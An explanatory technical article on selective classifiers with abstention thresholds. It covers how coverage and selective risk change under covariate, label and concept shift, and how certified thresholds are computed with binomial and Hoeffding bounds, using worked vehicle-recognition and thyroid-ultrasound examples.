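# How abstention thresholds behave when conditions change: error rates and abstention rates under distribution shift

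## Abstention thresholds, coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier is a classifier paired with a rule that decides, for each input, whether to answer or abstain. For example, a camera or radar system that recognises vehicles may either name the vehicle in an image or abstain, in which case the image usually goes to a human operator. Ideally, the system handles the easy images, where it makes few mistakes, and people handle the rest. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) name medical diagnosis and engineering as fields where a wrong prediction can have serious consequences and deferring to an expert makes sense.

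The system usually computes a confidence score for each image and abstains when the score falls below a fixed threshold. Engineers choose the threshold using labelled images they already have. When the system then runs on new images, perhaps from a different camera or showing different weather or vehicles, it may make more mistakes on the images it answers, abstain far more often than anyone planned, or both.

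The idea of letting a classifier abstain goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied classifiers with a "reject option" in 1957 and derived the best possible rejection rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) set up the risk-coverage framework that most later work uses.

### The confidence score

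The classifier takes an image $x$ and returns a label $\hat{y}(x)$ from a fixed list of classes, along with a confidence score $s(x)$. The score is used to rank inputs, and a higher score means the label is more likely to be correct.

The usual confidence score is the maximum softmax probability. The last layer of a neural network produces one raw number per class. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive values that add up to one. If the raw numbers for truck, bus and tank are 4, 2 and 1, the softmax values are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The label is "truck" and the confidence score is 0.84.

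The accuracy of predictions scored 0.84 is often far from 84%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Its average score was 86% on the digits it got wrong and 91% on random noise, which contains no digit.

The same experiments showed that the score is still useful for ranking. A digit that the network classified correctly had a higher score than one it misclassified about 97% of the time. On a harder set of photographs in a hundred classes, the figure was 87%.

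A selective classifier needs its scores only to rank inputs, as Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) observed in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Squaring every score, for example, preserves their order, so a threshold of 0.49 on the new scale accepts exactly the images that 0.70 accepted on the old one. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found that the common ways of rescaling scores into better probabilities do little to help a selective classifier, because they rarely change the order.

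At the same coverage, a confidence score that ranks inputs better can greatly reduce the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One was the maximum softmax probability, and the other was based on how much the output varied when the network was run many times with randomly chosen units switched off. When the system answered 60% of the images, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

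### The threshold and the two rates

Write $\tau$ for the abstention threshold. The system answers when $s(x) \geq \tau$ and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of all inputs that it answers:

$$\phi(\tau) = \Pr[\, s(x) \geq \tau \,]$$

The abstention rate is one minus coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among answered inputs only, where $y$ is the correct label:

$$R(\tau) = \Pr[\, \hat{y}(x) \neq y \;\mid\; s(x) \geq \tau \,]$$

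Selective risk covers only the inputs the system answers, so it means little without coverage. A recogniser that answers one image in a hundred, always correctly, has a selective risk of zero but is nearly useless. Multiplying coverage by selective risk gives $\phi(\tau)\,R(\tau)$, the share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer.

One threshold applied to one population gives one pair of numbers, its coverage and its selective risk. That pair is the operating point.

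(Some papers run the scale the other way. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, for instance, use a risk score, where a high number means a likely error and the system answers when the score is low. Putting a minus sign in front of the score converts one convention into the other.)

### A risk-coverage curve from ten images

To choose a threshold, engineers need calibration data, which are labelled examples held back from training. The table below uses ten images, which are far too few for a real system but enough to show the method. It lists them from highest to lowest confidence and marks each answer right or wrong. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the system answers that image and every image above it.

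| Image | Confidence score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0/1 = 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0/2 = 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0/3 = 0% |
| 4 | 0.91 | right | 40% | 0/4 = 0% |
| 5 | 0.88 | wrong | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 6 | 0.82 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 70% | 1/7 = 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
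| 9 | 0.55 | right | 90% | 2/9 = 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.43 | wrong | 100% | 3/10 = 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the last column against the one before it. Risk is zero up to 40% coverage, then rises to 20%, falls to 14.3%, rises to 25%, and ends at 30%, the error rate of a system that never abstains.

Suppose the operator will accept a selective risk of at most 15%, called the target risk and written $\alpha$. Image 7 is the lowest row that meets this target. Any threshold above 0.66 and no higher than 0.74 accepts image 7 and rejects image 8, so the engineer picks 0.70. On these ten images, the operating point is 70% coverage and 14.3% selective risk.

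Raising the threshold to 0.80 would make the system answer fewer images but increase its selective risk to 16.7%, because the image it drops is one it had answered correctly. Raising the threshold usually lowers selective risk, but the definitions don't guarantee this.

The classifier gets seven of the ten images right, so a perfect ranking would put those seven first and keep the selective risk at zero up to 70% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between this ideal curve and the real one the selective-classification gap. In this example, the gap at 70% coverage comes entirely from image 5, which the classifier got wrong with too much confidence.

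One error in seven answers could also be luck. If the true selective risk at this threshold were 30%, twice the target, seven answered images would still contain one error or none about a third of the time. To account for this, engineers choose a certified threshold so that the selective risk exceeds $\alpha$ only with some small, stated probability.

### What the system stores

The recogniser is deployed with only the threshold, 0.70, from this exercise. The 70% coverage and 14.3% risk are estimates, and they apply only to the population that the ten images came from. El-Yaniv and Wiener call coverage and risk "unknown quantities" because both are defined in terms of an underlying distribution that nobody sees directly.

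Selective risk depends on both the threshold and the population, but it is often written as $R(\tau)$, which shows only the threshold. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which deals with models that meet a series of changing conditions, includes the population as a subscript, $R_{\mathcal{D}}(\tau)$. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) treats the dependence similarly, keeping the answering rule fixed and recomputing the error and abstention rates over the new population.

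A system can abstain far more often on a new dataset, even with its thresholds unchanged. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examines ultrasound images of lumps in the thyroid and either suggests a biopsy, suggests no biopsy, or refers the image to a radiologist. It referred an image if its five networks disagreed too much, or if the estimated probability of cancer was neither clearly high nor clearly low. The system referred 31% of images in testing on the development dataset and 83.7% of 614 images from a second dataset, nearly three times the radiologist workload expected from the first figure.

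### How conditions change

Distribution shift is any difference between the population the calibration data came from and the population the system is used on. Researchers classify shifts by which distributions change and which stay the same. Here $p(x)$ is the distribution of inputs, $p(y)$ the distribution of classes, $p(y \mid x)$ the probability of each class given an input, and $p(x \mid y)$ the distribution of inputs within each class.

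Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a camera system trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a dark picture of a truck is still "truck". The classifier is exactly as likely to be right about any single image as it was before, but the mix of images that score 0.70 or higher changes. If the network often misclassifies dark images but still gives them high scores, the selective risk rises.

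In label shift, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$ does not. Suppose engineers calibrate the vehicle recogniser on a road where 90% of vehicles are trucks and 10% are tanks, and an army then moves it to a road where half are tanks. Trucks still look as they did on the first road, and so do tanks. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, argue that this is a natural assumption for recognition tasks because the object causes the sensor reading. Label shift can also change $p(y \mid x)$, so it is not a special case of covariate shift. For example, a blurry outline that a truck and a tank are equally likely to produce is a truck 90% of the time on the first road but only half the time on the second.

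The relation between input and label can also change while the inputs stay the same, which many papers call concept shift. For example, a recogniser might label vehicles as friendly or hostile by their type in a war where one side starts driving vehicles captured from the other. The images and their scores are the same as before, so coverage does not change. Some of the correct labels have flipped, but no score computed from the image can reflect this change.

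Finally, the system may meet a class that was never in its training data. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector built for European roads that encounters a Chinese sign. The classifier can only choose from its fixed list, so any answer it gives is wrong, and abstaining is the only good outcome. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to abstain that matter here: an input may be ambiguous between known classes, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. The maximum softmax probability compares the known classes with each other. It contains no direct measure of how strange the input is, and the 91% score on random noise is what that can look like in practice. (The names are a mess on this point. Liang and colleagues use "label shift" for unseen classes, while Lipton and colleagues use it for changed proportions of known ones. Here it always means changed proportions.)

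In practice, several conditions tend to change at once. In the thyroid study, the second dataset came from a different source, 38% of its images showed malignant lumps compared with 71.5% in the first, and the team had to crop the images by a different procedure. The review rate alone cannot show how much each difference contributed.

### Silent errors and excess abstention

A silent error is a wrong answer that the system accepted, so nobody was alerted. Image 5 in the table is an example. It scored 0.88, well above the threshold, so the operator never saw it. The thyroid system also made silent errors, even on the dataset it was developed on. It suggested that no biopsy was needed for 14 of 3,574 images of malignant lumps. This rate is low (0.39%), but in these cases the suggestion gives no reason to look again.

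Excess abstention is abstention, beyond the planned rate, on inputs that the system would have answered correctly. The definition allows for a planned rate because any threshold makes the system abstain on some of these inputs. At 0.70 the recogniser abstains on image 9, which it had right, and the engineer accepted that when choosing the threshold. Suppose fog then lowers the scores and the recogniser abstains on eight of ten images, five of which it would have named correctly. The plan allowed for one such image, so the other four are excess abstention.

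By this definition, a jump in the abstention rate is only partly excess. When Sadib and colleagues moved their system to the second dataset, the share of random pairs in which it ranked the malignant image above the benign one also fell, from about 94% to 79%. The system would probably have got some of the extra referred images wrong, and it was right to send those to a radiologist.

Excess abstentions are also easier to notice than silent errors. An operator can count abstentions as they arrive and see the queue grow without knowing any correct labels. Silent errors never enter the queue, so finding them requires checking answered images against their correct labels.

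## How both rates move when the threshold stays fixed

With the threshold fixed at 0.70, the recogniser's coverage depends only on the scores of the incoming images. Its selective risk depends on those scores and on how often the classifier is wrong at each score.

### Selective risk as an average over scores

Let $f(t)$ be the density of scores at $t$, roughly the share of inputs that score close to $t$. Let $e(t)$ be the error rate among inputs that score $t$. Coverage and selective risk then become

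$$\phi(\tau) = \int_\tau^1 f(t)\,dt, \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{1}{\phi(\tau)} \int_\tau^1 e(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Dividing $f(t)$ by the coverage gives $g(t)$, the density of scores among answered inputs only. Selective risk is the average of $e(t)$ weighted by $g(t)$. If a prime marks the new population, the change in selective risk splits exactly into two parts:

$$R' - R = \underbrace{\int_\tau^1 e(t)\,[\,g'(t) - g(t)\,]\,dt}_{\text{the scores move}} + \underbrace{\int_\tau^1 [\,e'(t) - e(t)\,]\,g'(t)\,dt}_{\text{the error rate at a given score changes}}$$

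*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a model's average loss the same way, but uses the whole input instead of the confidence score. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) showed that this split works with any summary of the input, and the confidence score is one such summary.

### Clear and hazy images

Suppose the recogniser receives two kinds of image, clear and hazy. It answers 90% of clear images and gets 2% of those answers wrong. It answers 40% of hazy images and gets 15% of those answers wrong. In the calibration data, 90% of images are clear, but the system then moves to a place where only 40% are. The table shows what happens to 1,000 images in each place.

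| | Images | Answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration: clear | 900 | 810 | 16.2 |
| Calibration: hazy | 100 | 40 | 6.0 |
| **Calibration: total** | **1,000** | **850** | **22.2** |
| New place: clear | 400 | 360 | 7.2 |
| New place: hazy | 600 | 240 | 36.0 |
| **New place: total** | **1,000** | **600** | **43.2** |

Coverage falls from 85% to 60%, which sends far more images to human reviewers. Selective risk still rises, from 2.6% to 7.2%. The system abstains on most hazy images, but their share of the images it answers rises from 5% to 40%.

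The same arithmetic applies to label shift, with trucks and tanks in place of clear and hazy images. The system still answers the same share of each class, with the same error rate, and only the proportions of trucks and tanks change.

These figures don't yet show which of the two causes is responsible, because they don't include the scores. Suppose half of the answered clear images score between 0.70 and 0.90 and half score 0.90 or more, with a 2% error rate in each band. Since haze lowers scores, suppose also that all the answered hazy images fall in the lower band.

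| Score band | Share of answers, calibration | Error rate, calibration | Share of answers, new place | Error rate, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 52% | 3.2% | 70% | 9.4% |
| 0.90 and above | 48% | 2.0% | 30% | 2.0% |

### If only the scores move

Suppose the error rate at each score stays the same, and errors become rarer as confidence rises. Every answered input then has a score at which the error rate is at most $e(\tau)$, the error rate at the threshold itself. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so

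$$R'(\tau) \leq e(\tau)$$

If the recogniser's scores were accurate probabilities, images scoring exactly at the 0.70 threshold would be wrong 30% of the time, and selective risk could never exceed 30%, however far the scores moved. That limit is twice the operator's target of 15%. To guarantee the target however the scores moved, the engineer would have to raise the threshold to 0.85 and accept lower coverage.

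In the haze example, the corresponding limit is 3.2%, the calibration error rate in the lower band. The actual selective risk in the new place is 7.2%, so the movement of the scores cannot explain the whole increase. Applying the two-part formula to the bands shows that it accounts for only 0.2 of the 4.6 percentage points by which selective risk rises. The higher error rate in the lower band accounts for the other 4.4.

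A pure covariate shift like this one doesn't change the classifier's chance of being right about any single image, but it can change the mix of images that share a score. Hazy images made up 9% of the answered images in the lower band in the calibration data and make up 57% in the new place.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives the exact condition under which this problem does not arise. Under covariate shift, the class probabilities at a given score stay the same if and only if the average of the true class probabilities, taken over all inputs with that score, stays the same. This condition is weaker than requiring the inputs themselves to stay the same. In the paper's example, one population centres on −0.5 and the other on +0.5, but the score and the true probability depend only on the distance from zero. Every score therefore has the same error rate in both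 populations, even though their inputs are quite different.

One way to get closer to this condition is multicalibration, which makes the scores accurate within many subgroups as well as on average. Predictions scored 0.80 are then right 80% of the time on both hazy and clear images. If the weather changed, the scores would shift, but a score of 0.80 would still mean 80% accuracy. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the method to covariate shift, provided that the functions used for the correction can closely approximate the density ratio between the old and new populations, which means that the subgroups have to capture whatever changes.

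The split between the two causes also depends on what the analyst holds fixed. Cai and colleagues' method would allow the analyst to hold weather fixed instead of the score. All 4.6 points would then come from the change in the mix of clear and hazy images, since the error rate for each type did not change. Both accounts are correct, but the threshold is applied only to the score.

### New degradations and unseen classes

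Suppose that 60% of the images have, instead of haze, a problem absent from the calibration data, such as a sensor fault that distorts the image but leaves the network confident. If the system answers 95% of these images and gets 30% of those answers wrong, then overall it answers 930 images in a thousand and gets about 178 wrong. Coverage rises to 93% and selective risk to 19%.

Here an engineer could not do the equivalent of the haze calculation in advance, because the 95% and the 30% apply to images that nobody had when setting the threshold. When Cai and colleagues explain a drop in performance, they give rare and unseen inputs a separate term, because old and new error rates can be compared only on inputs that both populations contain.

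An unseen class is different again, since every answer to it is wrong. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) calls this semantic shift and keeps it apart from covariate shift. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, model the inputs as a mixture in which a share $\pi$ comes from outside the known classes. If the system answers a share $\phi$ of the known inputs and a share $a$ of the unknown ones, its total coverage is

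$$(1-\pi)\,\phi + \pi\,a$$

Suppose 10% of inputs belong to an unseen class, and the system answers 30% of them. The other 90% are the original mix of clear and hazy images, of which it answers 85%. Total coverage is $0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.30$, or 79.5%. In a thousand images, the system makes 20 errors on known classes and 30 on the unseen class, which accounts for 60% of the errors but less than 4% of the answers. The selective risk is 50 errors in 795 answers, or 6.3%.

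Franc and colleagues compute selective risk over known classes only, which would leave it at 2.6% here, and they would report the 30% acceptance rate for unknown inputs separately. Neither number depends on $\pi$, which is usually unknown and can change from week to week, so their version is better for comparing systems. But someone relying on the answers would experience the 6.3%.

They also proved that examples of the known classes are not enough to learn a near-optimal rule for this problem without assumptions about the distributions. Ordinary calibration data contain only known classes, so collecting more doesn't help. Their method adds unlabelled inputs recorded in use, some of which belong to unknown classes.

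### Sliding along the curve, or leaving it

Sometimes a new operating point still lies on the old risk-coverage curve. Suppose a dimmer sensor lowers every score in the ten-image table by 0.10 and changes nothing else. The threshold of 0.70 now accepts only the six images that used to score 0.80 or more. Coverage is 60% and selective risk is 16.7%, as in the sixth row of that table. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 restores the original coverage and selective risk.

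Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the curve unchanged because, as Rabanser and Papernot note, the same inputs still make up the top 60%, or any other share.

In the haze example, the curve itself has changed. On the calibration population, the system answers 850 of every 1,000 images and gets 22.2 wrong. A stricter threshold that answered only 600 of them would produce at most 22.2 errors, so the old curve is at or below 3.7% at 60% coverage. The new point is well above it, at 7.2%. The engineer also can't restore the old operating point by lowering the threshold. The system already makes 43.2 errors in the new place, so its error rate at 850 answers would be at least 5.1%, even if every additional answer were correct.

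Higher coverage alone also can't explain the selective risk under the sensor fault. To reach the same 93% coverage on the calibration population, the system would have to answer 80 more images. Even if it got all 80 wrong, its selective risk would be 11%, compared with 19% under the fault. Rabanser and Papernot found that real curves moved farther from the ideal as they corrupted images more severely.

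The risk-coverage curve and the error rate at a given score can change independently. With the dimmer sensor, an image that scores 0.72 today would have scored 0.82 before, so the error rate at each score changes but the curve stays the same. If difficult images become more common while the error rate at each score stays the same, the best-scoring 60% of images will include lower scores than before, and the risk at 60% coverage will rise.

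### A limit from the density ratio

Under covariate shift, an engineer can bound the new risk if they know how much more common any input can become. The density ratio $w(x)$ measures this by dividing the density of input $x$ in the new population by its density in the calibration population. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage and selective risk under the assumption that $w(x)$ is at most a constant $B$ for every input.

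The product $\phi R$ is the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly. Each of those inputs becomes at most $B$ times as common, and the chance of an error on any one input stays the same. The new share of wrong answers therefore satisfies

$$\phi' R' \leq B\,\phi\,R$$

and dividing by the new coverage gives

$$R' \leq B\,R\,\frac{\phi}{\phi'}$$

If the system never abstains, both coverages are one, so the limit is $B$ times the old error rate. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) gives an example where the error rate can at most double, and notes that answering everything may then lead to a lower total loss than abstaining.

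Hazy images go from 10% to 60% of the total, so $B = 6$. The limit is $6 \times 2.6\% \times 85/60$, or about 22%. The actual risk is only 7.2%. The limit is so much higher because it multiplies all 22.2 calibration errors by six, even though most of them were on clear images, which became less common.

Someone who knows only $B$ can't give a tighter bound than 22%, though, because the true risk would be 22% if every image that the system answers wrongly had become six times as common. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes this kind of worst case as the loss on the worst part of the original data, which is the worst sixth when $B = 6$.

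*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) shows that the abstention rate can rise by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations assign to any one event. This distance is 0.5 between the two mixes of clear and hazy images, so the abstention rate could rise from 15% to at most 65%, though it actually rises to 40%.

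To use either limit, the operator must know something about the new population. Counting abstentions gives the new coverage but not $B$. For label shift, $B$ is the largest factor by which any class's share has grown. On the road where tanks went from 10% to 50% of vehicles, $B$ is 5.

The sensor fault and the unseen class have no finite $B$, because the calibration data contain nothing like them. Even if one in a thousand calibration images had shown the fault, $B$ would be 600 and the limit on selective risk would be far above 100%.

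### The four combinations

Coverage and selective risk can each rise or fall, in any combination. The table starts from the calibration mix, which has 85% coverage and 2.6% selective risk.

| Coverage | Selective risk | Possible cause | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | falls | Easy images become more common | Only clear images arrive: 90% and 2.0% |
| falls | falls | Difficult images score lower, and the system answers fewer of them | The haze thickens and the system answers only 5% of hazy images, still with 15% errors: 81.5% and 2.1% |
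| falls | rises | Difficult images become more common, and some still pass the threshold | Hazy images go from 10% to 60%: 60% and 7.2% |
| rises | rises | The network is confidently wrong about a new kind of image | The sensor fault affects 60% of images: 93% and 19% |

A fall in coverage is therefore weak evidence about errors, because it accompanies a lower risk in one row and a much higher risk in the next.

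Selective risk can also rise while coverage stays steady. Suppose 57% of images are clear, 13% are hazy, and 30% show the sensor fault. The haze lowers coverage and the fault raises it by the same amount, so coverage stays at the 85% the engineer planned for, but selective risk is 12%. The captured vehicles from the previous section are a simpler example. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies systems that pass low-confidence inputs to a second model, and lists a changed relation between inputs and labels among the situations where this approach can fail.

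### When a higher threshold helps

An operator who learns that selective risk has gone up will probably want to raise the threshold. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proved exactly when this is safe. Take any two scores $a < b$. Raising the threshold from $a$ to $b$ removes the inputs that score between them. Selective risk at the lower threshold is a weighted average of the error rate in the removed band, $e_{[a,b)}$, and the risk that remains:

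$$R(a) = \frac{\phi(b)}{\phi(a)}\,R(b) + \frac{\phi(a)-\phi(b)}{\phi(a)}\,e_{[a,b)}$$

Removing the band lowers the average error rate if the band has a higher error rate than the inputs above it, and raises the average if the band's error rate is lower. Doku calls a band with a lower error rate than the inputs above it an inversion zone. The theorem is that raising the threshold never increases selective risk if and only if there are no inversion zones.

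The ten-image table has an inversion zone between 0.70 and 0.80, where the classifier got the only image right. A simpler condition, that a higher score never goes with a lower chance of being correct, is enough to rule out inversion zones. It is stricter than necessary, because small misrankings can average out within a band.

To test the condition on the two score bands, suppose all the images with the sensor fault that pass the 0.70 threshold score at least 0.90, and the operator raises the threshold to 0.90.

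| Population | Error rate, 0.70 to 0.90 | Error rate, 0.90 and above | Coverage after raising | Selective risk after raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration mix | 3.2% | 2.0% | 85% → 40.5% | 2.6% → 2.0% |
| 60% haze | 9.4% | 2.0% | 60% → 18% | 7.2% → 2.0% |
| 60% sensor fault | 2.0% | 23.3% | 93% → 75% | 19.2% → 23.3% |

The higher threshold works in the haze, at a heavy cost in coverage. With the sensor fault it makes matters worse, because it discards clear images that the system mostly gets right and keeps the faulty ones. (Two bands can reveal an inversion zone but can't rule one out, since the theorem covers every pair of scores.)

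The calibration mix shows no inversion between these bands, so the engineer would not have discovered the problem by checking the calibration data. Doku sensibly recommends checking held-out data before deployment, but the result applies only to the population those data came from. The condition also does not determine whether risk stays near its planned value. The haze example meets it in both places, at least for the two bands, and selective risk still nearly triples.

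Inversions can also occur within one group even when average accuracy improves. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers on five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy improved on all five as the classifiers abstained more. But when the task was to identify celebrities' hair colour in photographs, accuracy fell in the worst-performing group, where the classifier was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.

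Jones and colleagues explain this with a quantity called the margin, which equals the confidence score when the answer is correct and the negative of that score when it is wrong. A score of zero means complete uncertainty. When the margins follow a bell curve, raising the threshold steadily increases accuracy on the answered inputs if the classifier would get at least half of all inputs right without abstaining, and steadily decreases it otherwise. A group that the classifier gets mostly wrong has little effect on average accuracy while it is rare, but a shift that makes it common can cause a higher threshold to lower accuracy for the whole population.

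Doku's own tests include one clear success, a system that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways. Its accuracy rose across five confidence bands, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest. Raising the threshold always improved accuracy, but at 93% accuracy the system answered only 3% of cases.

Film ratings gave a more mixed result. A model predicted how users would rate films, and its confidence score depended on how many ratings it had already seen. When Doku tested it on new users, the typical error fell steadily as the system abstained more, from 1.057 rating points with no abstention to 1.012 at 25%. When Doku instead trained it on early ratings and tested it on later ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 at 10% abstention, then rose to 1.035 at 25%. A user with many old ratings can get a high confidence score even if their taste has changed since.

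These differences are small and come from a single dataset. The theorem also concerns answers that are right or wrong, so it applies to errors in ratings only by analogy. Doku re-estimated the thresholds on the most recent ratings, but this did not help because the new thresholds used the same ranking, which was the source of the problem. The average error at 15% abstention was 1.032, against 1.028 with the old thresholds. A different confidence score, based on how closely five separately trained models agreed, brought the error down from 1.024 to 1.001 at 25% abstention, with only one small increase along the way.

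## Guaranteed thresholds when conditions do not change

Even if all the images the recogniser processes come from the same population as its calibration data, the engineer has to estimate each threshold's selective risk from the errors that happened to occur in that data.

### Lucky thresholds

In the ten-image example, the engineer chose 0.70, the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration data. That choice depended heavily on image 7. If the classifier had got that image wrong, the error rate among the seven accepted images would have been 29%, and the same rule would have given a threshold that accepts only the first four images.

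More data reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it. Suppose a threshold accepts 100 calibration images and has a true selective risk of 12%, against a target of 10%. About a third of the time, the model will make ten errors or fewer on those images, and the threshold will appear to meet the target. An engineer who tries 200 thresholds is much more likely to find one that passes by luck. Choosing the lowest threshold that passes therefore favours thresholds that look better than they are.

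The rule also leaves no margin, because it lowers the threshold until the measured error rate only just meets the target. If the measured rate is even slightly below the true rate, the true rate exceeds the target. Zhou and Wang tried the rule with a 5% target, and the true rate exceeded it in 49% to 73% of simulated trials.

### An upper limit for one threshold

Suppose instead that the engineer fixes a single threshold $\tau$ before looking at any calibration labels, and that $\tau$ accepts $k$ calibration images. These images are $k$ independent draws from the population of answered images, and the model's answer to each is wrong with probability $R(\tau)$. The number of errors $e$ therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $k$ tosses of a biased coin.

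The Clopper-Pearson upper limit, which dates from 1934, is the error rate $U$ at which $e$ or fewer errors would have probability exactly $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{k}{j}\, U^j (1-U)^{k-j} = \delta$$

If the true risk were above $U$, a result this good would occur with probability below $\delta$. The true risk is therefore at most $U$, except with probability $\delta$ over the draw of calibration data. The engineer can use the threshold if $U \leq \alpha$.

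With one error in seven answers and $\delta = 0.1$, $U$ is 45%, three times the operator's target. Ten images are too few to guarantee that target, because even ten correct answers would give a $U$ of 21%.

Hoeffding's bound is a simpler alternative, which adds a margin to the measured error rate:

$$\frac{e}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2k}}$$

Hoeffding's bound works for any loss between 0 and 1. Its margin is the same whether 1% or 50% of answers are wrong, even though low error rates can be measured more precisely. In a simulation by Zhou and Wang with 200 examples, a true error rate of 10% and $\delta = 0.05$, the average upper limit on the error rate was 18.7% with Hoeffding and 14.3% with Clopper-Pearson.

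Newer bounds track the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible error rate. Basu (2026) compared nine methods in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* and describes the betting bound as tighter than Clopper-Pearson. But Balaji (2026) points out in *Certified by Abstention* that for answers that are either right or wrong, the binomial test is already the most powerful test without added randomness. Neither a betting bound nor a refined Hoeffding bound gave more coverage in any of Balaji's 21 comparisons.

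### Correcting for many thresholds

The limit above holds for one threshold. If an engineer computes it for 200 thresholds, each limit can fail with probability $\delta$, and the chance that at least one fails could be far higher than $\delta$.

The Bonferroni correction reduces the allowed chance that each threshold's limit is too low to $\delta' = \delta/200$. All 200 limits then hold at once with probability at least $1 - \delta$, even though the thresholds share most of their images. The engineer can therefore look at every result and take the lowest threshold with $U \leq \alpha$.

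*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses this correction and describes a way to avoid it. The engineer chooses a threshold on one part of the labelled data, then computes its limit on another part. The engineer tests only one threshold on the second part, so the test can use the whole of $\delta$, but splitting leaves fewer images for it.

The list of thresholds also has to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels. Many systems use the calibration scores as candidates, which causes a problem because the image that sets the threshold is no longer a random draw from the images above it. Balaji proves that leaving this image out fixes the problem. The engineer counts errors only among calibration images that score strictly above the threshold, and the system answers only new images that do the same.

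### How many error-free examples a certificate needs

The smallest possible calibration set is one where every accepted image is correct. With $e = 0$, the Clopper-Pearson equation has only one term, $(1-U)^k = \delta'$, so $U = 1 - \delta'^{1/k}$. Requiring $U \leq \alpha$ gives

$$k \geq \frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For Hoeffding's bound, the margin alone must be at most $\alpha$, which gives

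$$k \geq \frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2\alpha^2}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and 200 candidate thresholds, $\delta'$ is 0.0005 and $\ln(1/\delta')$ is about 7.6. The table gives the number of error-free accepted images needed.

| | 10% target, one threshold | 10% target, 200 thresholds | 5% target, one threshold | 5% target, 200 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 22 | 73 | 45 | 149 |
| Hoeffding | about 115 | about 380 | about 460 | about 1,520 |

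Zhou and Wang observe that with 200 calibration images, Hoeffding's bound can't certify a 10% target even for a perfect classifier. Halving the target roughly doubles the number of images needed with the Clopper-Pearson bound but quadruples the number needed with Hoeffding's. The number of thresholds matters less because it enters through a logarithm, so going from one threshold to 200 multiplies the number of images needed by only 3.3.

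Real calibration sets contain errors, which quickly raise the number of examples needed. Balaji calculates that with 20 thresholds and $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, 51 accepted examples are enough if the system answers all of them correctly. If it gets 5% wrong, which is half the target rate, the engineer needs about 195. These numbers count accepted examples only, so a system that answers half its inputs needs about twice as many labelled examples in total.

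### The Geifman and El-Yaniv algorithm

Geifman and El-Yaniv reduced the number of tests by searching for the threshold instead of trying every candidate. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Sort the $m$ calibration images by confidence score.
2. Set the threshold at the score of the middle image, count the answers and errors, and compute the binomial upper limit with $\delta' = \delta/\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$.
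3. If the limit is below the target, move halfway towards the lowest score still in the search range, so that the system answers more images. Otherwise move halfway towards the highest.
4. After $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps, return the last threshold and its limit.

For 5,000 images, this takes 13 tests. The engineer still needs to check the limit the algorithm returns, because it can be well above the target if the scores rank images badly.

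Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 images for calibration and 5,000 for testing. They set $\delta$ to 0.001 and the target to 1%. The system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. They reported 38 such experiments on three datasets, and in every one the test error was below the limit the algorithm returned.

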